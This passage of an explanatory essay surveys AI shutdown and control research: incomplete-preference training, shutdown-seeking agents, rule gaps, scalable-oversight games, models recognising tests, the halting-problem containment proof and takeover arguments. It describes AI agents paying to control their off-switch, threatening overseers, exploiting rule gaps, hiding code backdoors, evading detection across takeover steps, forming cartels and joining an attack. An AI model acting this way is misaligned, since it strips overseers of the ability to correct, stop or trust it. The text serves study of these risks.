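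A request to stop could affect an agent in two ways. First, it could change the agent's beliefs, because people who urgently ask it to stop may have seen something it missed. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of benefit from carrying on, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected value of carrying on is 9, so it continues. If an engineer's warning raises the chance of disaster to 5 per cent, the expected value falls to −40, and the agent should welcome being switched off. Second, the request could matter in itself to an agent that cares about what people want. Such an agent would dislike tampering with its shutdown button after someone had asked it to stop, contrary to Thornley's last assumption.

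Both replies work only if the agent cares about more than profit. A company agent that counted only profit would hear the directors' warning, learn that they were worried about the river, and carry on. The reply about beliefs also requires the agent to think that people might know something it doesn't, the same condition that causes trouble in the off-switch game.

Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to do everything we want, or to dislike tampering with their shutdown buttons. Thorstad again replies that imperfect behaviour need not be catastrophic, giving the example of his dog, which does not always obey him but isn't going to eat him. He is right that the theorem doesn't establish how much an agent will care about people's wishes, but a designer who accepts his argument would still need a reliable way to make the agent care.

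### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's own solution is to give agents *incomplete preferences*. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may not prefer either. If she were exactly indifferent, a slightly higher salary in law would make her prefer law. If she still has no preference after the raise, her preferences are incomplete.

Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between courses of events of equal length. A company agent of this kind would rather earn 20 units than 10 in a ten-year run, so it would work hard. But it would have no preference between a ten-year run that earned 20 units and a one-year run that earned 1, so it should be unwilling to give up anything to make either more likely. Clark accepts that his argument about people's veto doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

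In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried to train simple agents to follow this pattern. The agents collected coins in a *gridworld*, a small board of squares, and could press a button that changed how long the game lasted. They earned reward for collecting coins, but the reward shrank if they kept choosing the same game length. The aim was to train agents to choose randomly between game lengths and collect as many coins as they could in whichever length they chose.

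The researchers scored the agents on *neutrality* and *usefulness*. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the maximum possible in a game of that length. The agents learned to score well on both, which Thornley and colleagues call initial evidence that the method could work for more advanced agents.

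Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the training to larger neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then gave the language models an unfamiliar test in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The online summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

| Model | Average chance of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
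|---|---|---|
| Qwen, without the training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, with the training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, without the training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, with the training | 23% | 0% |

The right-hand column overstates the training's success by making it look almost complete. An option with a 30 per cent chance is seldom the likeliest choice, so the column mostly misses it. A board would be unhappy with an agent that paid to control its own off-switch three times in ten. Still, the training roughly halved the behaviour in situations the models had not been trained on. Whether it would work on a far more capable system is unknown.

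### What a neutral agent gives up

The neural networks trained this way scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness than networks with a more ordinary reward, depending on the training method. Thorstad argues that this measure leaves out a large loss, because it reflects only how well agents use the time they have.

A game might offer one coin if it ends early and 100 coins if the agent presses a button to extend it. An ordinary agent would always press the button and collect 100 coins, while a neutral agent would press it half the time and average 50.5. The neutral agent would still get full marks for usefulness, because it collects all the coins available for the game length it chooses, whether that is one out of one or 100 out of 100. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

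Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes. The man reasons that he will be better off having kept the money whether or not he goes to jail. He forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail. The neutral agent similarly makes the best of each possible length of time without considering how much good it could do with more time.

A company agent trained to be neutral might refuse to pay for a generator that would keep it running through a power cut. The board could buy the generator itself, but it would have to notice every such need. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a *safety tax* and thinks that developers should establish how likely agents are to resist shutdown before accepting it. The decision also depends on how much harm they expect from an agent that resists. Giving up half the coins is absurd in a game, but a loss that large could be worth accepting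 in a system able to disempower humanity.

Some researchers combine these approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an agent helps a person whose goals it has to learn. Under *non-Archimedean* utilities, one consideration can outrank another so completely that no amount of the second can make up for a loss of the first. For example, a designer might rank obeying the off-switch above any amount of profit. But Soares and colleagues warn that an agent required to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

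### Agents that want to be switched off

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go much further and propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would have no reason to resist being switched off. People could make it useful by agreeing to switch it off once it had finished a task. It would also act as a tripwire, because an agent that became capable enough to escape human control would probably use its abilities to shut itself down.

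The obvious danger, shown in the table of shutdown rewards, is that an agent that values shutdown too highly could alarm the board into switching it off. If finishing the company's accounts would take three months and threatening the directors would take a day, the agent might prefer to threaten them. Making shutdown easier to get would reduce the incentive to make threats, but an agent that can switch itself off at any time won't do the accounts. Designers would also have to word the goal carefully, because an agent whose goal was to stay off for ever could have a reason to first stop anyone who might turn it back on.

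Thorstad drops Thornley's requirement that agents never encourage their own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe ought to want people to stop it.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers of language models have mostly not adopted these formal designs. Instead, they write down how they want a model to behave and train it to do so. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 versions, prohibits models from pursuing goals of their own, such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating computing power, and limits them to goals that follow from the instructions that legitimately apply to them.

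Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction, or decline to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to stop people from retraining it or shutting it down. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it.

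That reason resembles the one in the off-switch game, where a robot defers because it may be wrong and stops deferring once it trusts itself more than its overseer. But Anthropic does not want Claude's restraint to depend on how much Claude doubts its own judgement. A model that valued oversight for its own sake could be certain that the directors were making a mistake and still let them switch it off.

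No theorem guarantees that training will produce such a model, and a written rule is not evidence that it has done so. The rule also leaves the model to judge which oversight is legitimate and what counts as undermining it. An agent that wanted to keep running would have a reason to interpret "legitimate" and "undermining" in its own favour.

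## Why people cannot easily predict, bind by rules or check a smarter system

If a model has to judge which oversight is legitimate, people need some other way of knowing what it will do. They could try to predict its decisions, write tighter rules or check its work. All three become harder once the system understands its task better than people do, although some tasks remain manageable however clever the system is.

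### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than a human's. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The online essay *Vingean uncertainty*, which quotes Vinge's account, explains why such an intelligence is hard to predict, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves in order to build a program that played better than they did.

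A person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, as a commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects. But this would amount to running the program by hand, and it would take far longer than the game itself.

The programmers still knew that Deep Blue would try to win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn, but he is confident they will reach the airport because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, and can drive and find the way. One commenter saw nothing mysterious in this, because a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature easy to predict even if nobody knows when the heating will come on.

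Chess ratings put numbers on predictions of this kind. If one player's rating is d points below another's, the weaker player's expected score is:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

People can use Elo ratings to predict the result of a chess game without knowing the moves. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated 200 points below their opponent has an expected score of about 24 per cent. This falls to 9 per cent at 400 points and 1 per cent at 800. Someone who guessed each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time would get 40 in a row right about once in a trillion games. With an 800-point gap, the same person could still predict with great confidence that the stronger player would win.

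*Vingean uncertainty* also describes a program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would give to Deep Blue's moves. The observer expects the same from both programs on any single turn, but expects only Deep Blue to play well over a whole game. If RandomBlue makes a surprising move, it is probably a blunder, whereas a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably better than any the observer had noticed.

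When a capable agent does something odd, an overseer can't easily tell whether the action is useful or harmful. If the company agent bought a salt mine, directors who knew how clever it was would have some reason to trust the purchase without understanding it, but the same reasoning would lead them to approve a harmful purchase.

### Why the world differs from chess

In chess, everyone knows that both players want to win. Yudkowsky could not be confident of reaching the airport if he didn't know whether the driver meant to take him there, and directors who don't know what final goal their agent acquired in training have much the same problem predicting what it will bring about. Instrumental convergence helps a little because it lets them predict some sub-goals without knowing the final goal, but Gallow and Tarsney both found those predictions weak when nothing is known about what the agent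 wants.

Chess also limits both players to legal moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The wider world has no short list of possible moves. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house. They would understand a proposal to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution, because they lacked the facts that explain why it would work. Directors could similarly read an agent's whole plan without seeing what it would do.

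Extra intelligence doesn't help in a game simple enough for people to play perfectly. Even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. A system that plays such a game is easy to predict as long as it can do nothing else.

Some things are unpredictable for everyone. *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, from the research group AI Impacts, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks. A measurement a thousand times more precise, if physics allowed one, would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. Markets and weather would presumably surprise a superhuman agent too. But it could correct its course as it went, as a player with flippers can keep the ball in play without knowing where it will be 12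 bounces later.

The 9 per cent figure is not an estimate of humanity's chance against a system that is "400 points" cleverer, because a rating applies only among the players whose games produced it. Chess also gives both sides equal forces at the start, and no such rating exists for skills like running a company.

Vinge (1993) drew a more drastic conclusion from the difficulty of prediction, writing in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that the arrival of superhuman intelligence is a point where "our models must be discarded". *Vingean uncertainty* explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about cleverer minds. This rejection seems right for Deep Blue, whose programmers chose its goal. It is less reassuring for a system whose goal came out of training, because the prediction that a capable agent will achieve its goal is useful only to someone who knows the goal.

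### The cases that rules miss

Directors can forbid certain actions even if they can't predict what their agent will do. Such rules will have gaps, as contracts do. Contracts usually work anyway, largely because courts fill the gaps and both sides know roughly what a decent partner would do. But an optimiser may have a reason to look for gaps in its rules. For example, if the directors forbid the agent to buy competitors, the agent could lend them money on terms that give it control if they miss a payment.

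Small gaps in a set of rules matter much more when an agent can search for them. If there are 1,000 harmful strategies, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being covered by some rule, the probability that the rules cover them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. An agent that picked one strategy at random would hit an uncovered one only once in a thousand times, but an agent that searched through all of them would find at least one 63 per cent of the time. A more capable agent can usually think of more strategies, and with 10,000 the rules would cover them all only about once in 22,000 times.

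This calculation assumes that gaps in the rules occur independently, so it may be too pessimistic. One well-chosen rule can cover hundreds of strategies. If every gap came from the same possible drafting mistake, the rules would cover all 1,000 strategies 99.9 per cent of the time. Some gaps would also be useless to the agent.

### Broad prohibitions and default denial

A rule as broad as "do not harm people" would avoid the need to list cases. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics begin with such a rule, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, object that such laws assume both that programmers are willing and able to build them in and that the machine can't get beyond them.

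A broad rule closes many gaps. If the board forbade its agent to gain control of competitors by any means, the loan would breach the rule as clearly as a purchase. But such a rule is broad because it uses words like "harm" and "control", which somebody has to apply. If the agent applies them, it decides what the rule forbids. If people apply them, they have to recognise harm in plans they may understand no better than people in the eleventh century would have understood the air conditioner.

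Language models can often apply such words sensibly, but they may not when doing so would get in the way of a goal. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that capable models may treat safety principles as non-binding when they pursue aims of their own. It cites simulations in which models chose harmful tactics while acknowledging that they were breaking policy.

*Default denial* forbids everything that nobody has explicitly allowed. Banks use it when they give a clerk's computer access to a few functions and block the rest. It is much better than a list of prohibitions because it forbids even strategies that nobody has imagined. It also doesn't require people to be cleverer than the system, just as a chess program's skill doesn't help it make an illegal move.

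An agent limited to permitted actions can still combine them into something nobody would have permitted. With 50 permitted actions, it can choose among almost 98 quadrillion sequences of ten. For example, an agent allowed to place orders of up to $10,000 could buy a region's whole supply of a medicine through many small orders. A cap on total spending would prevent this, but designers can cap only the effects they have thought of.

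The list of permitted actions must also match what the system can physically do. A program limited to tic-tac-toe has at most nine squares to choose from, but Yudkowsky gives the far-fetched example of one that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Default denial is only as secure as the barrier that keeps the system to the permitted actions, and people have to build that barrier.

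Tight limits on a system also make it less useful to its owners. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to let a confined AI answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, which might be enough to identify a promising drug in a catalogue but would not be enough to run a company.

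Pierucci and colleagues propose instead to change what an agent gains by breaking a rule. Their "governance graph" specifies who may act, what others can observe and what an agent loses by taking each action, and backs this with rewards and sanctions. Like the fines for the polluting factory, these sanctions deter an agent only if it is likely enough to be caught, so the proposal works only as well as people, or other AI systems, can check what the agent has done.

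### Checking work beyond the checker

A board that checks its AI agent faces a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party relies on another that knows more about the work and may have different goals. Employers handle this with audits, bonuses and the threat of dismissal, which all depend on somebody being able to tell good work from bad.

Checking work can be far easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is a solution. Formal mathematical proofs can also be far easier to check than to find. A plan for entering a new market is hard to check, because its results may take ten years to appear and judging its forecasts may take as much knowledge as making them. Software falls in between, because a test can confirm that a program does what its owner wanted but may not reveal what else it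 does.

The amount of output to check is another difficulty. As MIRI points out, current systems write prose and computer code orders of magnitude faster than any person. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and ten of them are harmful, an auditor who reads 100 chosen at random has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one.

Other AI systems could read all 10,000, and they might help people judge work that people could not judge alone. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Suppose a plan depends on a chain of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The debaters can keep halving the stretch they disagree about, and after about ten rounds the judge has only one step to examine and doesn't need to learn the whole plan. This works only if a step makes sense on its own and the debaters don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

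### How oversight changes as the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens.

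The researchers took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and fitted curves to show how general ability affected skill in each role. They then used the curves to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight | Role that gained more from general ability |
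|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate appears to have much the best results, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. In Backdoor Code, the stronger models won more often because more of their altered programs worked. They were no better at hiding the flaws. This is mildly encouraging, although the flaws were simpler than those in real attacks.

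These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model, once people have reason to trust it, oversees a slightly stronger one. A chain can raise the chance of success. Suppose that, in an oversight game, an overseer is 600 points better than an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to skill in either role. If the system that needs oversight is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer, an overseer that takes it on directly is 400 points behind and has a 9 per cent chance of success. If the chain has five steps of 200 points, each overseer is 400 points ahead and succeeds 91 per cent of the time, so the chance that all five succeed is about 62 per cent.

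However, if an overseer and an opponent of equal ability were evenly matched, extra steps would only make success less likely. Designers therefore need to find tasks that favour the overseer from the start. The results for debaters are promising because more capable models were hardly any better at misleading the judge.

A 62 per cent chance of success would still be unacceptable for a dangerous system. Engels and colleagues compare AI oversight with American safety standards, which require that a nuclear reactor suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. They also point out that the total risk grows each time people repeat the process. If each new generation of AI brought a 1 per cent chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall to one half after about 69 generations.

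The results are weak evidence about real superhuman systems. The games are simple, the models were following instructions to play a deceptive role, and the calculation treats each step in a chain as independent. In a real chain, an overseer with hidden faults could pass them on to every later model.

### Recognised tests and unreadable reasoning

People can also test a system before relying on it, but Pierucci and colleagues cite work showing that models can behave differently depending on whether they recognise that they are in a test or in real use. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had already shown a version of this when it took the vending simulation for a test.

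When a model can recognise tests, its measured violation rate can be far lower than its rate in real use. For example, a model might break its rules 10 per cent of the time when it believes a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, testers will measure a violation rate of 1 per cent. If a later version recognises 99 per cent, the measured rate will fall to 0.1 per cent, although the model behaves no better in real use. Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. The model would also break its rules less often in real use if it often mistook real work for a test.

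Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can check it for signs of a harmful plan. This can reveal a bad reason for an action that looks innocent, such as the purchase of the salt mine. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Overseers who can't follow a system's reasoning have to judge it by its actions, and the purpose of those actions may not be clear until it is too late to prevent harm.

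AI systems may also improve the methods of checking. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, from August 2026, are an attempt to have AI do some AI safety research. How far people can rely on such work depends on the kind of result. If a new method for detecting lies scores better on statements people already know to be true or false, they can confirm the improvement without understanding how the AI found it. They cannot confirm an argument that a superhuman system is safe without understanding the argument. The automated researcher can also learn to raise a score without improving the method being tested.

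### A proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues claim that no check on a superintelligence could be perfect, however much help people had. Their proof depends on the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

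The argument about harm goes as follows:

1. Assume that a program called Harm can always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. T runs in isolation and harms nobody by itself, so the new program causes harm if T stops and causes none if T runs for ever.
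4. Harm's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
5. No program can determine this in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of how programs are written, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which a computer can easily check. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived, because no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent.

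To extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. If so, guaranteeing its safety would mean solving the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

The claim became narrower over time. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, called containment impossible in principle, while the published version says this only of "total containment". It also says that approximate methods could, at best, make the error rate arbitrarily small, but not zero. The Max Planck Society announced the paper under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a much broader claim than the paper makes.

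### Why one system may still be controllable

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge answered the proof in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The proof shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every possible program, but a company wants to know about the one program it is going to run. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but individual theorems, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) likewise notes that the halting result still allows a program to answer correctly for some inputs.

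CSER also challenges the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out the steps of any program, but people don't execute arbitrary programs, and what they do follows some logic. Engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A guard that blocked every program would never let a harmful one through, but it would not meet this definition because it would also block harmless ones. A more useful guard could accept only programs that come with a proof that they meet a stated safety condition, and no theorem rules this out. The developer would have to find the proof, and the guard would only have to check it, which is usually much easier.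 This is also a form of default denial, so it would exclude many safe and useful systems.

Alfonseca and colleagues use *busy beavers* to illustrate how hard even tiny programs can be to analyse. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. Among programs with just five states, the best known wrote 4,098 symbols and took 47,176,870 steps. When the paper appeared, nobody had proved that this program held the record. An online group of researchers completed a computer-checked proof in 2024. With six states, the best program that the paper lists writes a number of symbols that is more than 18,000 digits long. Particular cases can therefore be solved with enough effort, but the effort needed can grow extremely fast as programs get larger.

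The practical difficulty is more serious than the theoretical one. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that *formal verification*, mathematically proving that a program behaves correctly, works only for restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would have to deal with the whole world. CSER accepts that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice and considers this a great potential source of risk.

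Its advice to write transparent programs is also hard to follow with today's AI, because a language model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, and not from code that developers write line by line. Engineers could prove that the software running a model always stops after a certain number of words, but they would still have no proof that the model's advice was harmless, partly because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of harm.

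### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Yampolskiy takes the most pessimistic view. In 2012 he wrote that nobody should ever let an AI out of confinement, and he has since argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI. His argument is strong against claims that the risk can be eliminated. But where it relies on results about computation, CSER's objection applies to it too, because a limit on judging all programs doesn't show that people must fail with a particular one.

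Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Nobody has proved that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones every day, confident that it won't. The researchers doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory can't settle whether it would be.

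Alfonseca told Yuan (2021) that he thought even an AI of human ability would be impossible to control fully, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but societies manage because other people can usually limit the damage one person does. A system far more intelligent than people would threaten this safeguard only if its intelligence gave it enough power to overcome everyone's efforts to stop it.

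## Whether greater intelligence is enough to overcome human constraints

An agent that outthinks its directors doesn't automatically own anything or have authority over anyone. Suppose the company agent works out how to build a chip factory at half the usual cost. It would still need land, machines, a building permit and people willing to work for it. Anyone who expects such a system to escape human control has to explain how it would turn better thinking into power.

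Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "power" to mean anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. He separates the claim that AI systems will gain power from the claim that people will lose it. For example, an AI that earned a fortune from a new medicine would gain power, but everyone else might be healthier and have as much say as before. Tarsney also treats the danger from a superhuman power-seeker as a premise that needs its own support. Such an agent might leave people powerless, use its power for a final goal that was terrible for them, or harm them while seeking power.

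### A decisive lead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. He thought the first superintelligence was more likely to gain one if AI improved very quickly, because its rivals would have less time to catch up.

Suppose two AI projects double their research output at the same rate, and one is six months ahead. The leader produces about 1.4 times as much as its rival if output doubles every year, and 64 times as much if it doubles every month. But the rival might copy or steal the leader's methods, and 64 times as many designs would not give the leader 64 times as many weapons.

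MIRI expects machines to pass people quickly, partly because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. That figure doesn't measure how much faster a machine thinks, since transistors must switch an enormous number of times for a language model to produce a single word. MIRI also points out that an AI can be given ten times as much computing power mostly by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. A commenter on MIRI's essay objects that its conclusion relies on very fast progress. If people first had several years to work with nearly human-level systems, they might learn how to control the systems that came next.

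Superintelligence may not be necessary to overcome human constraints. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems of human-level ability could become dangerous by rivalling humanity in numbers and resources. It compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet. If a company could run 10 million copies of a human-level system around the clock, they would work as many hours as 42 million people with 40-hour weeks. At first, though, the systems would depend on chips and electricity that people controlled.

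### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, give the best-known version of the pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity even if it began as a program without a body. It could earn or steal money online, then pay, persuade or deceive people into doing physical work for it. With their help it could develop unforeseen technology and eventually build machines so that it no longer needed people. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* adds that trying to counter, contain or keep up with such systems would be risky.

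Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the system would overcome human constraints, but they don't claim to know how, just as a spectator can expect a chess program to win without knowing its moves. However, a strong chess player who starts without most of their pieces can lose to a much weaker one. The prediction therefore depends on what resources the system starts with and whether it can get more before people stop it.

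Suppose a takeover needs 20 steps, and people have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each one. They would have a 64 per cent chance of noticing at least one. If the system took enough care to cut the chance at each step to 0.5 per cent, the overall chance would fall to less than 10 per cent. To stop the takeover, people would also have to understand what they had noticed and act in time.

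Lawfare's review calls the book's central thesis unproven, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. But their account does establish that an AI's lack of a body is weak protection, since people already carry out instructions from employers they have never met.

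### Chimpanzees, conquistadors and physicists

People often compare a superintelligence's power over humanity to humanity's power over chimpanzees, which are stronger than people but now depend on them to survive. Yet one unarmed person in a forest has little power over a group of chimpanzees. Human power came from large groups that cooperated and passed on knowledge for thousands of generations. Copies of an AI could share what they learned much faster, which makes the comparison more worrying. But the comparison may also understate people's ability to constrain an AI, because chimpanzees didn't design people, control their food supply or watch them for signs of danger.

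Another comparison is with Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and had conquered the Aztec capital by 1521. Tens of thousands of indigenous allies fought on his side, and smallpox had already killed many of the city's defenders. There is no evidence that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs, so the conquest is better evidence of the importance of weapons, disease and alliances than of intelligence. It also shows that a small force can exploit divisions among its opponents, as an AI might do by helping one government against another. But famous conquests are a biased sample because they leave out failures such as Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition. He led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with much the same advantages, and only four survived to reach Mexico.

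More reassuringly, intelligence doesn't automatically bring authority, at least within the human range. Many brilliant people never rule anyone. In June 1945 a group of scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, urged the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They understood the weapon better than almost any official did, but the government used it anyway. However, those scientists were not trying to take power and could not copy themselves, and the gap in intelligence between a physicist and a president is tiny compared with the gap Bostrom has in mind.

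### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions adapted. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they divide intelligence into capability and power, and expect people to keep most of the power even when AI is far more capable than it is today. A growing share of human work would consist of directing and controlling AI.

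Narayanan and Kapoor stress in a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that many of the limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI. It therefore can't remove them by improving its own design. If the company agent doubled its intelligence overnight, it would still have the same spending limit and need the same permits.

Physical work is one such limit because, as O'Reilly notes, nobody rebuilds factories, farms or railways overnight. Suppose developing a new material takes two years of thinking and eight years of experiments. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast would still need about eight years. If it also chose its experiments well enough to need only a quarter of them, it would finish in about two. Physical bottlenecks therefore slow a superintelligence less when good thinking can replace more experiments. They also protect people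 less if the AI can take over existing machines instead of building its own.

According to *The Power of Intelligence*, some abilities may have a ceiling not far above the human level, either because people already do the task almost perfectly or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would be bad at it. An essay in the magazine Persuasion argues more broadly that almost every process of improvement levels off, and that intelligence is not a single quantity on which machines and people can be compared. Both points may well be right, but improvement could level off far above human ability, and particular skills, such as hacking, could make an agent dangerous whatever its overall intelligence.

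Rival AI systems could also constrain one another. If ten companies had equally capable systems and one system attacked, the other nine could help stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor would compare that attacker with people who have their own AI tools, since better AI helps both sides. This defence depends on the other systems being trustworthy. The vending-machine agents formed cartels with their competitors, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Even if rivalry stopped any one system from dominating, people might still have little influence.

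Institutions already constrain people who are cleverer than their overseers. A bank can constrain traders who could outwit their manager by having different people make trades and pay for them. Suppose a fraud needs approval from ten people, and a dishonest trader has an independent 20 per cent chance of fooling each of them. The fraud will succeed about once in ten million attempts. An AI that could fool each person 90 per cent of the time would succeed about 35 per cent of the time. Adding approvers can therefore stop even a very skilled manipulator, but each one adds much less protection than it would against the trader.

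Narayanan and Kapoor go further and claim that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthrough. That looks too confident after the attack on Hugging Face. They could reasonably reply that the attack was an engineering failure, which engineers can fix. But their claim would then depend on companies surviving such failures and learning from them.

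They also expect AI to spread slowly. Their examples from 2024 and 2025 are that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on a given day nearly a year after release, and that only about 12 per cent of doctors in an American survey asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. More recent evidence is mixed. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

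oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that an impact can arrive gradually without resembling the impact of past technologies. This is a good objection to any argument that relies on speed alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the external limits, though they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and more probably so if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

### How people could lose control without a fight

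External limits protect people only while people keep them in place. A board can raise its AI agent's spending limit because the agent spends well, and stop reading the agent's reports because they are always right. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says Narayanan himself imagines a future in which AI makes most of the decisions that a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook makes now. It points out that people turned to work that used their brains when machines replaced human muscle, and asks what people will turn to when machines replace brains as well.

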